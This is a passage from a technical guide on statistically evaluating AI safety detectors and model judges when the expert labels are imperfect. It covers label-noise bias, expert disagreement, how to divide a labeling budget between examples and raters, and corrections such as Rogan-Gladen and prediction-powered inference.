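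Gröger and colleagues first repeated the analysis with each expert left out in turn, counting a diagnosis as wrong only if both remaining experts said so. SelfClean remained the best program each time. It scored between 56% and 60%, where guessing scores 50% and ranking every wrong diagnosis above every right one scores 100%.

This check is less demanding than it appears, because it can only remove diagnoses from the list of wrong ones. The majority of three experts had found 33 wrong diagnoses, and leaving out one expert reduced this to 30, 26 or 27, depending on the expert. These counts imply that the experts were unanimous on 25 of the 33 and split two to one on the other 8. But an alpha of 0.42 implies that just one expert called the diagnosis clearly wrong for roughly 75 more photographs, and these counted as correct throughout.

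Their second check was a bootstrap over both experts and examples. They drew three experts and 400 photographs with replacement 1,000 times, each time taking the majority label and recalculating the scores. SelfClean's 95% interval was 44% to 67%, which includes the score expected from guessing and overlaps the intervals of all its rivals. The order of the programs was fairly stable, but there were too few data to show that the best one did better than guessing.

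Safety evaluators can run both checks on a sensitivity, but with three experts the bootstrap is only a rough guide. In 78% of rounds, the bootstrap draws the same expert at least twice, and that person's vote decides every label. It also can't represent an expert who thinks differently from all three.

### How wrong labels distort sensitivity

The table of the two physicians also shows that a detector can appear less sensitive than it is when evaluators score it against one physician's labels. Suppose the detector replaces the second physician and has the same sensitivity (90%) and specificity (95%). At a base rate of 10%, it flags 333 of the 540 messages that the first physician calls hazards, so its sensitivity appears to be 62%. At a base rate of 50%, it flags 1,625 of 1,900, or 86%.

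Most of the error at the lower base rate comes from harmless messages. The 4,000 messages contain 400 hazards, of which the physician recognizes 360. The physician also mislabels 5% of the 3,600 harmless messages, which adds 180 false hazards. The detector correctly leaves 171 of those 180 alone, and the evaluators count each as a missed hazard. In general, if π is the base rate, S and F are the detector's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, and s and f are the same quantities for the labels:

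apparent sensitivity = [ πsS + (1 − π)fF ] / [ πs + (1 − π)f ]

When π is small, the terms with (1 − π) dominate unless f is also very small. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) simulated this effect in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, using labels that a language model extracts from radiology reports. At a base rate of 10%, a perfect detector appeared to catch only 53% of cases when scored against labels with perfect sensitivity but 90% specificity. (Their abstract gives this figure for 95% specificity, but the formula gives 69% there.) Raising the labels' specificity from 90% to 100% reduced the uncertainty in the detector's sensitivity by up to 24 percentage points, while the same improvement in the labels' sensitivity reduced it by at most 6.

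In the running example, the problem mainly affects the 12 hazards among the 200 real messages. If the physicians' consensus wrongly flagged 2% of harmless messages, about 4 of the 12 would be harmless, and Qwen's 3 of 12 might really be 3 of 8. The same error rate would add only one or two false hazards to the 132 written hazards.

Labeling more messages doesn't reduce this bias; it only narrows the interval around the wrong value. At the 10% base rate, the detector's 95% interval is 58% to 66% with 4,000 messages and 61.3% to 62.1% with 400,000. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) derives the corresponding bias in a model's estimated accuracy when people check its answers imperfectly. That bias depends only on the checkers' two error rates and the model's true accuracy.

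If the labels' false-alarm rate f is known and the mistakes are independent, evaluators can undo the bias:

true sensitivity = (flagged by both − f × flagged by the detector) / (labeled hazards − f × all messages)

In the example this is (333 − 0.05 × 540)/(540 − 0.05 × 4,000) = 306/340, or 90%. But the correction is very sensitive to f when hazards are rare. Assuming that f is 3% instead of 5% gives 75%, and assuming 7% gives an impossible 114%. Estimating f requires examples with more trustworthy labels, and Choi and colleagues show that labeling more of the other examples doesn't remove the uncertainty in this estimate. Without the more trustworthy labels, one fallible label per item generally can't determine the true figure.

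### When experts and system make the same mistakes

The 62% figure depends on the detector's mistakes being unrelated to the physician's. Their mistakes will often be related because both read the same short text. For example, a message that describes a heart attack as indigestion may mislead both.

When the detector makes the same mistake as the physician, it is scored as correct. If it makes exactly the same mistakes, wrongly flagging the same 180 harmless messages and missing the same 40 hazards, its apparent sensitivity is 100%. If their mistakes overlap as little as possible, its apparent sensitivity is 59%. A detector that actually catches 90% of hazards could therefore score anywhere from 59% to 100% against the same physician.

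Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, calculates limits of this kind in reverse, from the apparent figures to the true ones, without assuming independence. One application is a widely used rapid COVID-19 test, which missed 15.4% of the infections that a laboratory PCR test found in the study behind its US emergency authorization. Suppose PCR never gives a false positive but finds only 90% of infections. The rapid test then caught 84.6% of that 90%, or 76% of all infections, plus an unknown share of those that PCR missed. That share adds at most 4 points, because few people with a negative PCR result had a positive rapid test. The rapid test's true miss rate was therefore between 20% and 24%.

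If the two tests had made independent mistakes, the 15.4% would have been correct. Obradović notes that independence is often implausible when both tests use the same kind of sample, such as a nasal swab. Evaluators of AI systems can calculate similar limits if they have a credible range for the experts' error rates. The limits may be wide, but they show how much a published sensitivity depends on assuming independence.

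### Remedies and what they assume

The table shows the detector's apparent sensitivity at the 10% base rate for several ways of combining labels. Each expert is as accurate as the physicians above, all mistakes are independent, and the true sensitivity is 90%.

| Standard | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|
| One expert | 62% |
| Majority of three experts | 85% |
| Two experts, with a perfect adjudicator for disagreements | 88% |
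| Only messages that two experts both call hazards | 88% |
| Three experts' vote shares as weights | 62% |

Most of the other approaches are based on independent double labeling, in which two experts label every example without seeing each other's labels or the system's output. This shows how much they disagree, but not who is right or what mistakes they share. Keeping only the hazards both experts agree on removes most false hazards, but it also drops 19% of the real ones. Those are probably the subtler ones, so dropping them can make the system look better than it is.

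When experts make mistakes independently, majority vote works well because two of them rarely mislabel the same message. If each expert wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages, a majority of three wrongly flags only 0.7%. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is no more accurate than one expert. How many experts to hire depends on the cost of their time and how much their mistakes overlap.

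In adjudication, the experts discuss their disagreements or a further expert decides them. This requires few extra labels, because the two physicians disagree on only 414 of the 4,000 messages. A further expert no better than the first two would give the same result as a majority of three, with about two thirds of the labels. Adjudication assumes that a right answer exists and that the experts will find it rather than defer to the most senior or most insistent person. Evaluators should adjudicate the disagreements between experts. If they adjudicate only the examples on which the system and a label disagree, mistakes shared by the system and the label will still count as successes.

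Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication would have helped their psychiatrists. Longer discussion might have produced conformity instead of independent judgment, and one psychiatrist would have had to give up a clinical philosophy. They also quote Expert B's remark that "there's no blood test for a good response" and question whether a right answer existed.

Latent-class models estimate the true labels from the pattern of votes. The best-known, published by Dawid and Skene in 1979, assumes that each expert has unknown error rates, which can differ between hazards and harmless examples. An algorithm starts with the majority labels and uses them to estimate each expert's error rates. It then recalculates the probability that each example is a hazard, giving more weight to experts who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

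The model assumes that experts' mistakes are independent given the true label, and small panels provide too little data to test this. Two experts' yes-or-no labels provide three independent numbers, but the model has five unknowns: the base rate and two error rates per expert. Three experts provide seven numbers for seven unknowns, leaving none to check the assumption. If two of the three learned the same mistaken rule, the model will probably rate them as accurate because they agree, and rate the third, who is right, as less accurate.

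In *STABLEVAL*, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) compared methods for combining labels. In their simulations, the Dawid-Skene model came closer to the truth than majority vote, especially when some labelers were unreliable. On a real set of medical summaries with few labelers, both gave slightly steadier results than the paper's new method. The researchers acknowledge that reliability estimates can be unstable when there are few labelers or few labels.

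Their own method uses soft labels, which keep the uncertainty instead of forcing each example into one category. An example with a 70% probability of being a hazard counts as 0.7 of a hazard, and a system that flags it gets 0.7 of a catch. Vote shares are a common source of these probabilities, but they can be inaccurate. At these error rates, a message that one of three experts flags has only a 2% probability of being a hazard, yet it gets a weight of 0.33. Vote shares therefore give the same estimate as a single expert, 62%, while probabilities from a correct latent-class model would give 83%. Adding the detector to the model as a fourth rater would remove the remaining bias if its mistakes are independent of the experts'.

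Evaluators can also report results separately for each expert, without assuming who is right. Suppose Expert A calls 40 of 300 chatbot replies harmful and Expert C calls 90 harmful. A filter catches 36 of A's 40 (90%, with a Wilson interval of 77% to 96%) and 54 of C's 90 (60%, interval 50% to 70%). A pooled figure would hide this 30-point difference between experts, which is larger than the sampling error in either estimate.

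### Error or legitimate difference

If the disagreement comes from labeling errors, the filter in this example has one true sensitivity. Expert A overlooks harmful replies, Expert C flags harmless ones, or both, and the evaluators need better labels or a correction. If the experts hold different legitimate standards, the filter has two correct sensitivities, and the claim that it "catches at least 80% of harmful replies" is incomplete without a stated standard. The evidence is consistent with the claim under A's standard and contradicts it under C's. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging the experts in such a case is a policy choice, because it creates a standard that none of them holds.

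*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes disagreements caused by misunderstanding the task, by ambiguous instructions and by different values. The researchers took 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people, fitted a simple set of rules to each person's labels, and compared these with rules fitted to safety experts' labels. Some people had marked a conversation unsafe because the user said something harmful, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others thought it unsafe for a chatbot to change the subject instead of refusing, which the instructions didn't address clearly. Misunderstandings call for better training, and ambiguity calls for clearer instructions, but the researchers caution that clarifying an instruction often means choosing between values.

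Before choosing a remedy, evaluators can check whether experts disagree because of error or because of different values. They can ask experts to relabel some examples after a few weeks, since labels that change at random are error. They can also split a vague question into specific ones and see whether the disagreement shrinks. If experts still disagree after reading each other's reasons, and each gives the same answer as before, different values are the more likely explanation. Many evaluations will contain both kinds of disagreement. For example, experts may disagree about whether a patient's two drugs interact dangerously, which is a question of fact, and about how readily a chatbot should send a distressed user to a crisis line, which depends partly on how they weigh a missed emergency against an unwanted referral.

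The choice matters because a remedy for one kind of disagreement can make the other worse. Majority vote removes independent mistakes, but it also erases any type of harm that only a minority recognizes. Oesterling and colleagues suggest protecting minority views by adding minority groups' rules to the majority's, so that a reply counts as unsafe if any group considers it unsafe. If the disagreement is error, counting a message as hazardous whenever any expert flags it includes every expert's false alarms. With three experts of the accuracy assumed above and a base rate of 10%, more than half of the messages flagged by at least one expert would be harmless, and the detector that catches 90% of hazards would appear to catch 42%.

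## Dividing a budget between more examples and more experts

In Basu and colleagues' study, three physicians each labeled all 400 cases, for a total of 1,200 judgments. With the same number of judgments, the three could have split 1,200 different cases among them, or 12 physicians could each have labeled the same 100. The best plan depends mainly on whether the examples or the experts vary more, and on whose judgment the result should represent.

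### The variance of an average score

Suppose K experts all rate the same N chatbot replies, scoring a reply 1 if they consider it harmful and 0 if not. The average of all the scores estimates the harm rate, and its variance is:

σ²_item/N + σ²_rater/K + σ²_residual/(NK)

Here σ²_item measures how much the replies differ, and σ²_rater measures how much the experts differ in strictness. σ²_residual covers all other variation, such as when an expert is strict only about medication advice or would answer differently on another day. Adding replies reduces the item and residual terms but not the rater term, because a strict expert stays strict however many replies there are.

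Suppose, for example, that the variances are 0.15 for items, 0.005 for raters and 0.05 for the residual. The harm rates different experts would report then have a standard deviation of √0.005, or about 7 percentage points. With three experts and 100 replies, the variance of the average is 0.15/100 + 0.005/3 + 0.05/300 = 0.0033, so the standard error is 5.8 points. With 400 replies it is 4.6 points, and adding more replies cannot bring it below √(0.005/3), or 4.1 points.

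This floor matters if the claim is about experts in general, because another three psychiatrists might be stricter. If the claim is only about these three, perhaps because they set a hospital's policy, the rater term drops out and the standard error is 4.1 points with 100 replies and 2.0 with 400. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on such calculations, Kishore (2026) accepts either claim but asks researchers to state which one they are making.

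The experts don't all have to rate the same replies. Statisticians call a design crossed if they do and nested if each expert rates a different set. In a nested design with equal shares, the variance is (σ²_item + σ²_residual)/N + σ²_rater/K. The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, for several ways of spending 1,200 judgments:

| Plan | Claim about experts in general | Claim about these experts |
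|---|---|---|
| 1 expert, 1,200 replies | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| 3 experts, the same 400 replies | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| 3 experts, 400 different replies each | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| 12 experts, the same 100 replies | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| 12 experts, 100 different replies each | 2.4 | 1.3 |

For a claim about experts in general, having three experts label different replies instead of the same ones reduces the error only a little. Splitting the same 1,200 replies among 12 experts nearly halves it.

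In a comparison of two systems, differences in the experts' strictness mostly cancel out if the same experts rate both, but the experts may still prefer different systems. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated the emojis that language models produced for 290 sentences. Claude 3 Haiku ranked first, fourth or last, depending on which annotator the researchers left out. The researchers calculated that they would need 27 annotators for at least 80% of the variance in the models' average scores to reflect real differences between models, and that with three annotators no number of sentences would be enough.

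### Simulations that favor many ratings

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) studied how much data it takes to show that one model matches human ratings better than another. Few real datasets have many ratings per item, so the team fitted distributions to existing ratings, such as toxicity scores for social media comments, and simulated larger datasets. One simulated model drew its responses from the same distribution as the human raters, and the other from a slightly distorted one. Each model and the human pool gave K responses to each of N items.

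With the total N × K fixed, using fewer items with more responses each was often better in the simulations, up to about 100 responses per item. This was true when the metric was the distance between a model's average response and the average human rating on each item. On that metric, even 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters each to give a significant result. When the metric was the number of items on which each model came closer to the human average, adding items helped more than adding raters.

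*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) extended the simulations to categorical ratings. One of its datasets was DICES, in which 123 people rated 350 chatbot conversations for safety. When the metric was agreement with the most common label, the smallest sufficient budget was 1,000 ratings, with one per conversation. When the metric compared the full distribution of labels, 500 ratings were enough, with 80 per conversation.

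Both studies treated ratings of different items as independent, as if each item had new raters. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, dropped that assumption. All 123 DICES raters had rated every conversation, so the researchers could draw a random group of raters and keep each person's ratings together. They compared this with drawing new raters for each conversation.

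Keeping raters together made differences harder to detect. When the worse model had 20% of its responses randomly altered, the smallest budget that sufficed for the distance metric rose from 1,000 to 2,500 ratings. For agreement with the most common label, it rose from 25,000 to more than 50,000, the largest budget in the study. With 30% altered, the budgets for these two metrics stayed the same, but the p-values were higher. In a separate dataset where the same people had rated batches of 20 comments, accounting for the batches raised fivefold the budget needed for agreement with the most common label.

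### Studies that favor one rating

Research on summarization and translation supports the opposite advice. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) had 60 people rate the coherence of news summaries and another 60 rate their repetitiveness. Each person rated summaries of five articles, and each set of articles went to three people. Steen and Markert then simulated other designs using a statistical model fitted to the ratings. In these simulations, for the same number of judgments, giving every annotator different articles always had more power to detect differences between summarizers than having annotators share articles.

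*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) studied professional translators, who are closer to the experts in a safety evaluation. Three translators had marked the errors in each machine translation of 181 documents, and the researchers simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings. They measured how often a repeat of a study would preserve the order of every pair of systems that differed significantly. Rating each translation once consistently gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. Having the same translator rate every system's version of a document also helped, roughly doubling stability for English-to-German translation compared with unrestricted assignment.

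*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that, with a large enough budget, collecting one label per example gives the best chance of identifying the more accurate of two yes-or-no classifiers. The proof assumes that each label comes from a randomly chosen person who is right more often than not. A numerical check of nearly five billion combinations of settings, including small test sets, found no exception.

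On a fixed labeling budget, one label per example is better for detecting a gap between two classifiers than a majority of three. If labels are correct with probability q, label errors shrink the expected gap to 2q − 1 times its true size. At q = 80%, a true gap of 5 points shrinks to 3.0 points. A majority of three is correct 89.6% of the time, so the gap shrinks only to 4.0 points, which is 1.32 times as large as with one label. But buying three labels per example leaves a third as many examples, which makes the standard error √3, or 1.73, times as large. For any q, the majority enlarges the expected gap by a factor of 1 + 2q(1 − q), which never exceeds 1.5, so it can't make up for the lost examples.

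Dorner and Hardt list exceptions that matter for safety evaluations. Repeated labels can be worthwhile if the aim is to estimate one system's accuracy precisely, if examples are expensive, or if label errors favor the worse classifier.

### Why the results conflict

Much of the conflict comes from the metric. A metric based on the range of opinion about each example needs many ratings per example, because one label can't show whether 10% or 40% of experts would object to a reply. When a metric averages over examples, independent label errors partly cancel. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) summarizes the 2025 simulations and recommends more examples for majority-vote accuracy and more raters for the range of opinion. Its broader statement that three to five raters per example are often too few doesn't apply to every evaluation, since a team that only wants to know which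 of two filters is more accurate may need just one rater per example.

In the simulations, each model also gave K random responses per item, so raising K averaged out randomness in the models as well as in the human ratings. Many safety tests lack the model randomness, as when a filter gives one fixed verdict per message. In the translation study, the documents were the larger source of noise, so adding documents worked better than adding ratings.

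Crossed designs also tie the number of ratings per example (K) to the number of raters. If the same raters judge every DICES conversation, one rating per conversation means one person supplies all the ratings. A low K then performs badly partly because there are so few raters. Steen and Markert instead kept the number of annotators the same and changed only whether they judged the same articles. The two sets of results are compatible because a claim about people in general needs many raters, but not necessarily many ratings of each example.

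### From a pilot to a split

The variances that determine the best split are rarely known in advance, so evaluators should start with a small crossed pilot. Suppose four experts independently label the same 40 replies and call 8, 10, 12 and 16 of them harmful. Kishore's tutorial estimates variances with lme4, a free package for R. For this pilot, the command is:

```
lmer(score ~ 1 + (1|example) + (1|expert), data = pilot)
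```

The rater variance is also easy to estimate by hand. The four experts' rates of 20%, 25%, 30% and 40% have a variance of 0.0073. If the residual variance is 0.05, it contributes 0.05/40, or about 0.0013. The remaining 0.006 is the estimated rater variance, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points between experts.

Four experts give only a rough estimate of that standard deviation, however, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 32 points. In Kishore's simulated example, three language models acting as raters also give a rough estimate, a variance of 0.077 with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Evaluators should therefore check how their plan would perform if the experts differ more than the pilot suggests.

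Suppose the evaluators want a standard error of 4 points for experts in general, with a rater variance of 0.006 and the item and residual variances used earlier. Three experts can't achieve this with any number of replies. Six need 334 replies, about 56 each, and ten need 200, or 20 each. The ten-expert plan takes 134 fewer judgments but four more experts, so it is cheaper if recruiting and training each extra expert costs less than about 34 judgments do.

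These plans give each reply one label, which is best when replies are cheap to collect. With the same item and residual variances, labeling every reply twice is worthwhile only if collecting a reply costs more than six judgments. If the evaluation compares two systems, the same expert should judge both outputs for a given prompt.

Estimating sensitivity takes more care, because messages that a single expert wrongly labels as hazards bias the estimate when real hazards are rare. In the earlier example with 4,000 messages and a 10% base rate, a second expert could check only the 540 messages that the first flagged. If the experts' mistakes are independent, counting only the hazards that both confirm raises the detector's apparent sensitivity from 62% to 88%. This takes 4,540 judgments, compared with 8,000 for labeling every message twice.

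### Working with two or three experts

A team with only two or three experts can still precisely estimate how those experts judge. Suppose three psychiatrists each label 100 different replies, drawn at random, and find 20%, 29% and 38% of them harmful. The average is 29%, and a 95% interval for the average these three would reach if they each labeled every reply runs from about 24% to 34%. The team should also have all three label the same small set of replies, since otherwise it can't tell whether they differ in strictness or merely received different replies.

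The interval for psychiatrists in general is much wider. The three rates are independent because each psychiatrist labeled different replies. Their standard deviation of 9 points gives a standard error of 9/√3, or 5.2 points. With only three values, the usual multiplier of 1.96 rises to 4.30, so the interval runs from 7% to 51%. With two experts, the multiplier is 12.7, which makes the interval too wide to be useful in practice.

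Ignoring this uncertainty can produce false findings. Steen and Markert simulated studies in which three annotators rated every summary and the summarizers were equally good. Standard tests that treated all the ratings as independent found a significant difference in about 40% of studies, instead of the expected 5%.

If the claim has to cover experts in general, a little time from many outside experts reduces uncertainty more than a lot of time from the same three experts. With the variances from the start of this section, ten experts who each label 20 different replies give a standard error of 3.9 points from 200 judgments, compared with 4.6 points from 1,200 judgments when three experts all label the same 400 replies.

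## Using a model judge to extend a small set of expert labels

Ten psychiatrists who label 20 replies each produce 200 labels. A language model can score thousands of replies in the same time, so many evaluators use one in place of a human, called a model judge. Model judges make systematic mistakes, such as scoring long answers too generously. Evaluators can correct for these mistakes by having the judge score every reply and the experts label a random subset. The subset shows how the judge's scores differ from the experts', and the judge's scores on the full set add precision.

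The same design can correct any scorer that is easy to run, including the keyword parser in the running example. But Qwen produced only 144 replies to hazards, so a physician could have read them all. Arawjo recommends a judge only when there are too many replies to label by hand and the human raters largely agree.

### Why high agreement is not enough

Many researchers check a judge against a sample of human labels, report a high agreement score, and then run ordinary statistical tests on the judge's raw scores. These tests can give very wrong results if the judge makes different mistakes on the systems being compared.

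Suppose two models each give harmful replies 10% of the time. The judge catches 90% of the harmful replies from both, but it wrongly flags 3% of model A's harmless replies and 6% of model B's, perhaps because B writes longer ones. So it flags 11.7% of A's replies and 14.4% of B's. Its kappa against a perfect expert is 0.75, which researchers conventionally call "substantial agreement". With 500 replies per model, a standard test on the judge's scores finds a significant difference in 24% of studies, although the models are equally harmful. With 2,000 replies it does so in 72%, and with 10,000 in almost all. Scoring more replies makes the false finding more likely, because the difference the test detects comes from the judge's bias.

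In Arawjo's simulations for the evalstats package, published in September 2026, the risk of a false positive was often greatest when agreement was high. On five-point ratings, the false-positive rate peaked at agreement scores of 0.80 to 0.90 for most measures of agreement, and fell to the expected 5% only above 0.99. This is probably because heavy noise in a judge's ratings masks its bias. As the noise shrinks, agreement rises and the remaining bias becomes easier to detect. For pass/fail labels, a higher kappa reduced the risk, but a kappa of 0.81 still came with a false-positive rate of about 37% in one setting.

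Arawjo also built an example from 860 real essays on four topics by US students learning English. Six language models scored the essays, and their average served as the judge. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the judge's kappa against two trained raters was 0.66. The judge's scores differed significantly between topics overall (p = 0.00019) and in three of the six pairwise comparisons. But the trained raters had scored all 860 essays, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47), with topic averages between 3.06 and 3.15 on a five-point scale. The judge had overrated one topic by 0.15 points and underrated another by 0.06.

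When Arawjo corrected the test using the 120 human-labeled essays, the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.31). Across 300 random choices of those essays, the corrected analysis would have produced a publishable false finding 3.7% of the time, whereas the raw judge scores produce one whichever essays the raters label.

A judge's bias can also hide a real improvement. In a simulated example, Arawjo biased a judge toward long answers and used it to test a change that made answers better but shorter. The judge's scores showed no difference, despite an agreement score of 0.83. After a correction based on 15 labels per version, the estimated improvement was 1.43 points on a 25-point scale, close to the true 1.5.

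### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 for disease screening, works backward from the share of replies that the judge flags. Let π be the true share of harmful replies, S the judge's sensitivity and C its specificity. The judge flags the harmful replies it recognizes plus some harmless ones:

p = πS + (1 − π)(1 − C)

Solving for π gives the correction:

π = (p + C − 1) / (S + C − 1)

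If a judge with 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 8% of replies, the true rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03/0.80, or 3.75%. More than half of its flags are false alarms. If its specificity is 92% instead, the estimate is zero, because such a judge would flag 8% of replies even if none were harmful. With any lower specificity, the estimate is negative.

A few dozen expert labels are too few to distinguish these cases. Suppose the 95% specificity comes from 40 harmless replies, of which the judge correctly left 38 unflagged. The Wilson interval for specificity then runs from 83% to 99%. At the upper end, the estimated share of harmful replies is 7.9%, and at any specificity of 92% or lower it is zero. The sensitivity is even less certain, because a random sample of about 40 replies would contain only one or two harmful ones. If the sensitivity were 50% instead of 85%,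 the estimate would rise from 3.75% to 6.7%.

The Rogan-Gladen correction would need about 2,600 expert-labeled harmless replies to estimate the true rate to within one percentage point, even if the judge's sensitivity were known exactly. If experts instead labeled that many random replies and counted the harmful ones, they would get a margin of about 0.7 points without the judge. The correction is therefore most useful when the judge's error rates are already known from earlier work.

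Dobi and colleagues, who use a language model to label content at Pinterest, normally report the uncorrected rate. They correct it when the labeler's false-alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, or when its bias approaches the smallest change they need to detect. In the example above, the false-alarm rate is more than half of the measured rate.

The correction can't help if the judge flags nothing. With p = 0, the formula gives zero if specificity is perfect and a negative number otherwise, whatever the sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes such a case in a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. An automated gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, although human review found 23 distinct defects. Because the gate missed all 23, the lack of flags put no useful upper limit on the defect rate. It would have done so if an outside study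 had shown that the gate catches most defects.

The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate passed all 220. The developers had set the gate to fail only on crashes, missing responses and a few fixed checks, and had never connected it to the judge's quality scores. Evaluators should therefore check which output they are correcting, because a correction based on the judge's notes might have worked even though one based on the gate's verdicts could not.

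### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't need the judge's sensitivity or specificity. It starts with the judge's average score on the unlabeled replies, then adds the average difference between expert and judge on the labeled ones:

estimate = average judge score (unlabeled) + average of (expert label − judge score) (labeled)

Suppose experts label a random 200 of 2,000 replies. The judge flags 8% of the other 1,800 as harmful. Among the 200, it wrongly flags ten harmless replies and misses one harmful one, so the experts' harmful rate minus the judge's is (1 − 10)/200, or −4.5%. The estimated harmful rate is therefore 8% − 4.5% = 3.5%.

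If the judge overestimates the harm rate by 4 points on average, the first term is 4 points too high and the second subtracts 4 points. The estimate is therefore unbiased however poor the judge is, as long as the experts' subset is random. With n unlabeled and m labeled replies, the variance is:

Var(judge score)/n + Var(expert label − judge score)/m

For the example, this gives a standard error of 1.7 points and a 95% interval of about 0.1% to 6.9%.

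Using the expert labels alone would give a variance of Var(expert label)/m. PPI is therefore more precise only if the differences between expert and judge labels vary less than the expert labels do, by enough to offset the first term. This condition often fails when harms are rare. When 3.75% of replies are harmful, the expert labels have a variance of only 0.036. The judge with 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity disagrees with the experts on 5.4% of replies. The differences then have a variance of 0.052, so plain PPI is less precise than using the expert labels alone.

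A tuned version, PPI++, solves this by giving the judge a weight λ:

estimate = average expert label + λ × (average judge score on unlabeled replies − average judge score on labeled replies)

A weight λ of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives plain PPI. The variance of the estimate is lowest when λ is n/(n + m) times the covariance between expert and judge scores, divided by the variance of the judge's scores. This best weight is 0.35 in the example. It gives a variance equal to 1 − ρ²n/(n + m) times the variance of an estimate from the expert labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between expert and judge scores.

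The table compares the methods when experts label 200 of 2,000 replies, using the large-sample formulas and the same judge throughout. The last two columns show how many expert labels would give the same precision without a judge.

| Method | Standard error, 3.75% harmful | Standard error, 40% harmful | Equivalent labels, 3.75% harmful | Equivalent labels, 40% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 1.3 points | 3.5 points | 200 | 200 |
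| Rogan-Gladen | 2.1 points | 2.9 points | 79 | 291 |
| PPI | 1.7 points | 2.4 points | 120 | 417 |
| PPI++ | 1.1 points | 2.2 points | 279 | 491 |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this ranking of the three corrections holds for large samples with any imperfect yes-or-no judge that does better than chance. Rogan-Gladen comes last partly because it uses the expert labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, without using how many harmful replies the experts found. It also divides by S + C − 1, which magnifies every error when the judge is weak. In simulations with a judge of 60% sensitivity and specificity, its intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

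### How good the judge has to be

For PPI++, Arawjo gives the number of expert labels that the combined data are worth, where N is the total number of replies:

effective labels = m / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N))

Arawjo recommends a judge with a ρ² of at least 0.4, which makes each expert label worth about 1.5 labels. A judge with a ρ² below about 0.2 isn't worth using. These thresholds correspond to kappas of roughly 0.6 and 0.43. Kappa therefore helps predict how much precision a judge will add, but the correction is still necessary even when kappa is high.

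Even unlimited judge scores can't increase the effective number of expert labels by more than a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²). At a ρ² of 0.4, 30 expert labels with 300 judge scores give as precise an estimate as about 47 expert labels alone, and a million judge scores would raise that only to 50. For more precision than that, evaluators need a better judge or more expert labels.

The value of ρ² also depends on how common the harm is. The judge in the table has a ρ² of 0.66 when 40% of replies are harmful, but only 0.31 when 3.75% are. Evaluators who validate a judge on a set enriched with harmful replies will therefore overestimate how much it helps with ordinary traffic.

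Chen and colleagues tested the corrections on real human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers, with human labels for a random 10% of each dataset (about 41 to 49 labels). The 90% intervals for one model's win rate averaged 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan-Gladen, 35 to 44 with PPI and 27 to 30 with PPI++. An ordinary interval from the human labels alone would have been about 23 to 26 points wide. Even the best correction failed to narrow the interval because the judges were weak. Their sensitivity and specificity added up to between 1.14 and 1.46, where 1 is chance and 2 is perfect.

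With large samples, PPI++ is guaranteed in theory to do at least as well as the expert labels alone. With 15 to 50 labels, however, its estimate of how much weight to give the judge is unreliable. To compensate, Evalstats resamples the labeled data to see how consistently the judge appears informative, adjusts the weight accordingly, and widens the interval to reflect the remaining uncertainty. It reports no corrected statistics with fewer than 15 expert labels, and Arawjo advises at least 30 for each system or condition.

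Another approach for small samples is to estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, while keeping each error rate within a range that the expert labels make plausible (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*). This adds some bias but reduces variance. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. A version that treats replies separately according to the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. Because of the added bias, the method is better suited to a best estimate than to a safety claim that needs a guaranteed error rate.

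### Reusing expert labels for another model

PPI needs expert labels on replies from the model under evaluation. Rogan-Gladen needs only the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which a team could measure once and reuse for every new model. This would save a lot of expert time, but it assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on every model's replies.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied what happens when that assumption fails. Write J for S + C − 1. If the team uses error rates from an old model, the estimate for a new model is off by:

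[ π × (change in sensitivity) − (1 − π) × (change in specificity) ] / J

where π is the new model's true rate, J is the old model's value, and each change is the new model's value minus the old one's. For rare harms, almost everything depends on specificity. Suppose the judge's specificity was 95% on the old model but is 93% on the new one. With a sensitivity of 85% and a true harm rate of 3.75%, the correction gives 6.2%. A change of 2 points in specificity has made the new model look over 60% more harmful than it is.

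PPI++ doesn't avoid this problem if it uses expert labels for another model's outputs. If the judge has the same error rates on both models, their flag rates differ by J times the difference in their true rates, so any method that compares flag rates has to divide by J. Fiedler proves that PPI++ with labels from another model is unbiased only with a weight of 1/J, which turns it into the Rogan-Gladen correction.

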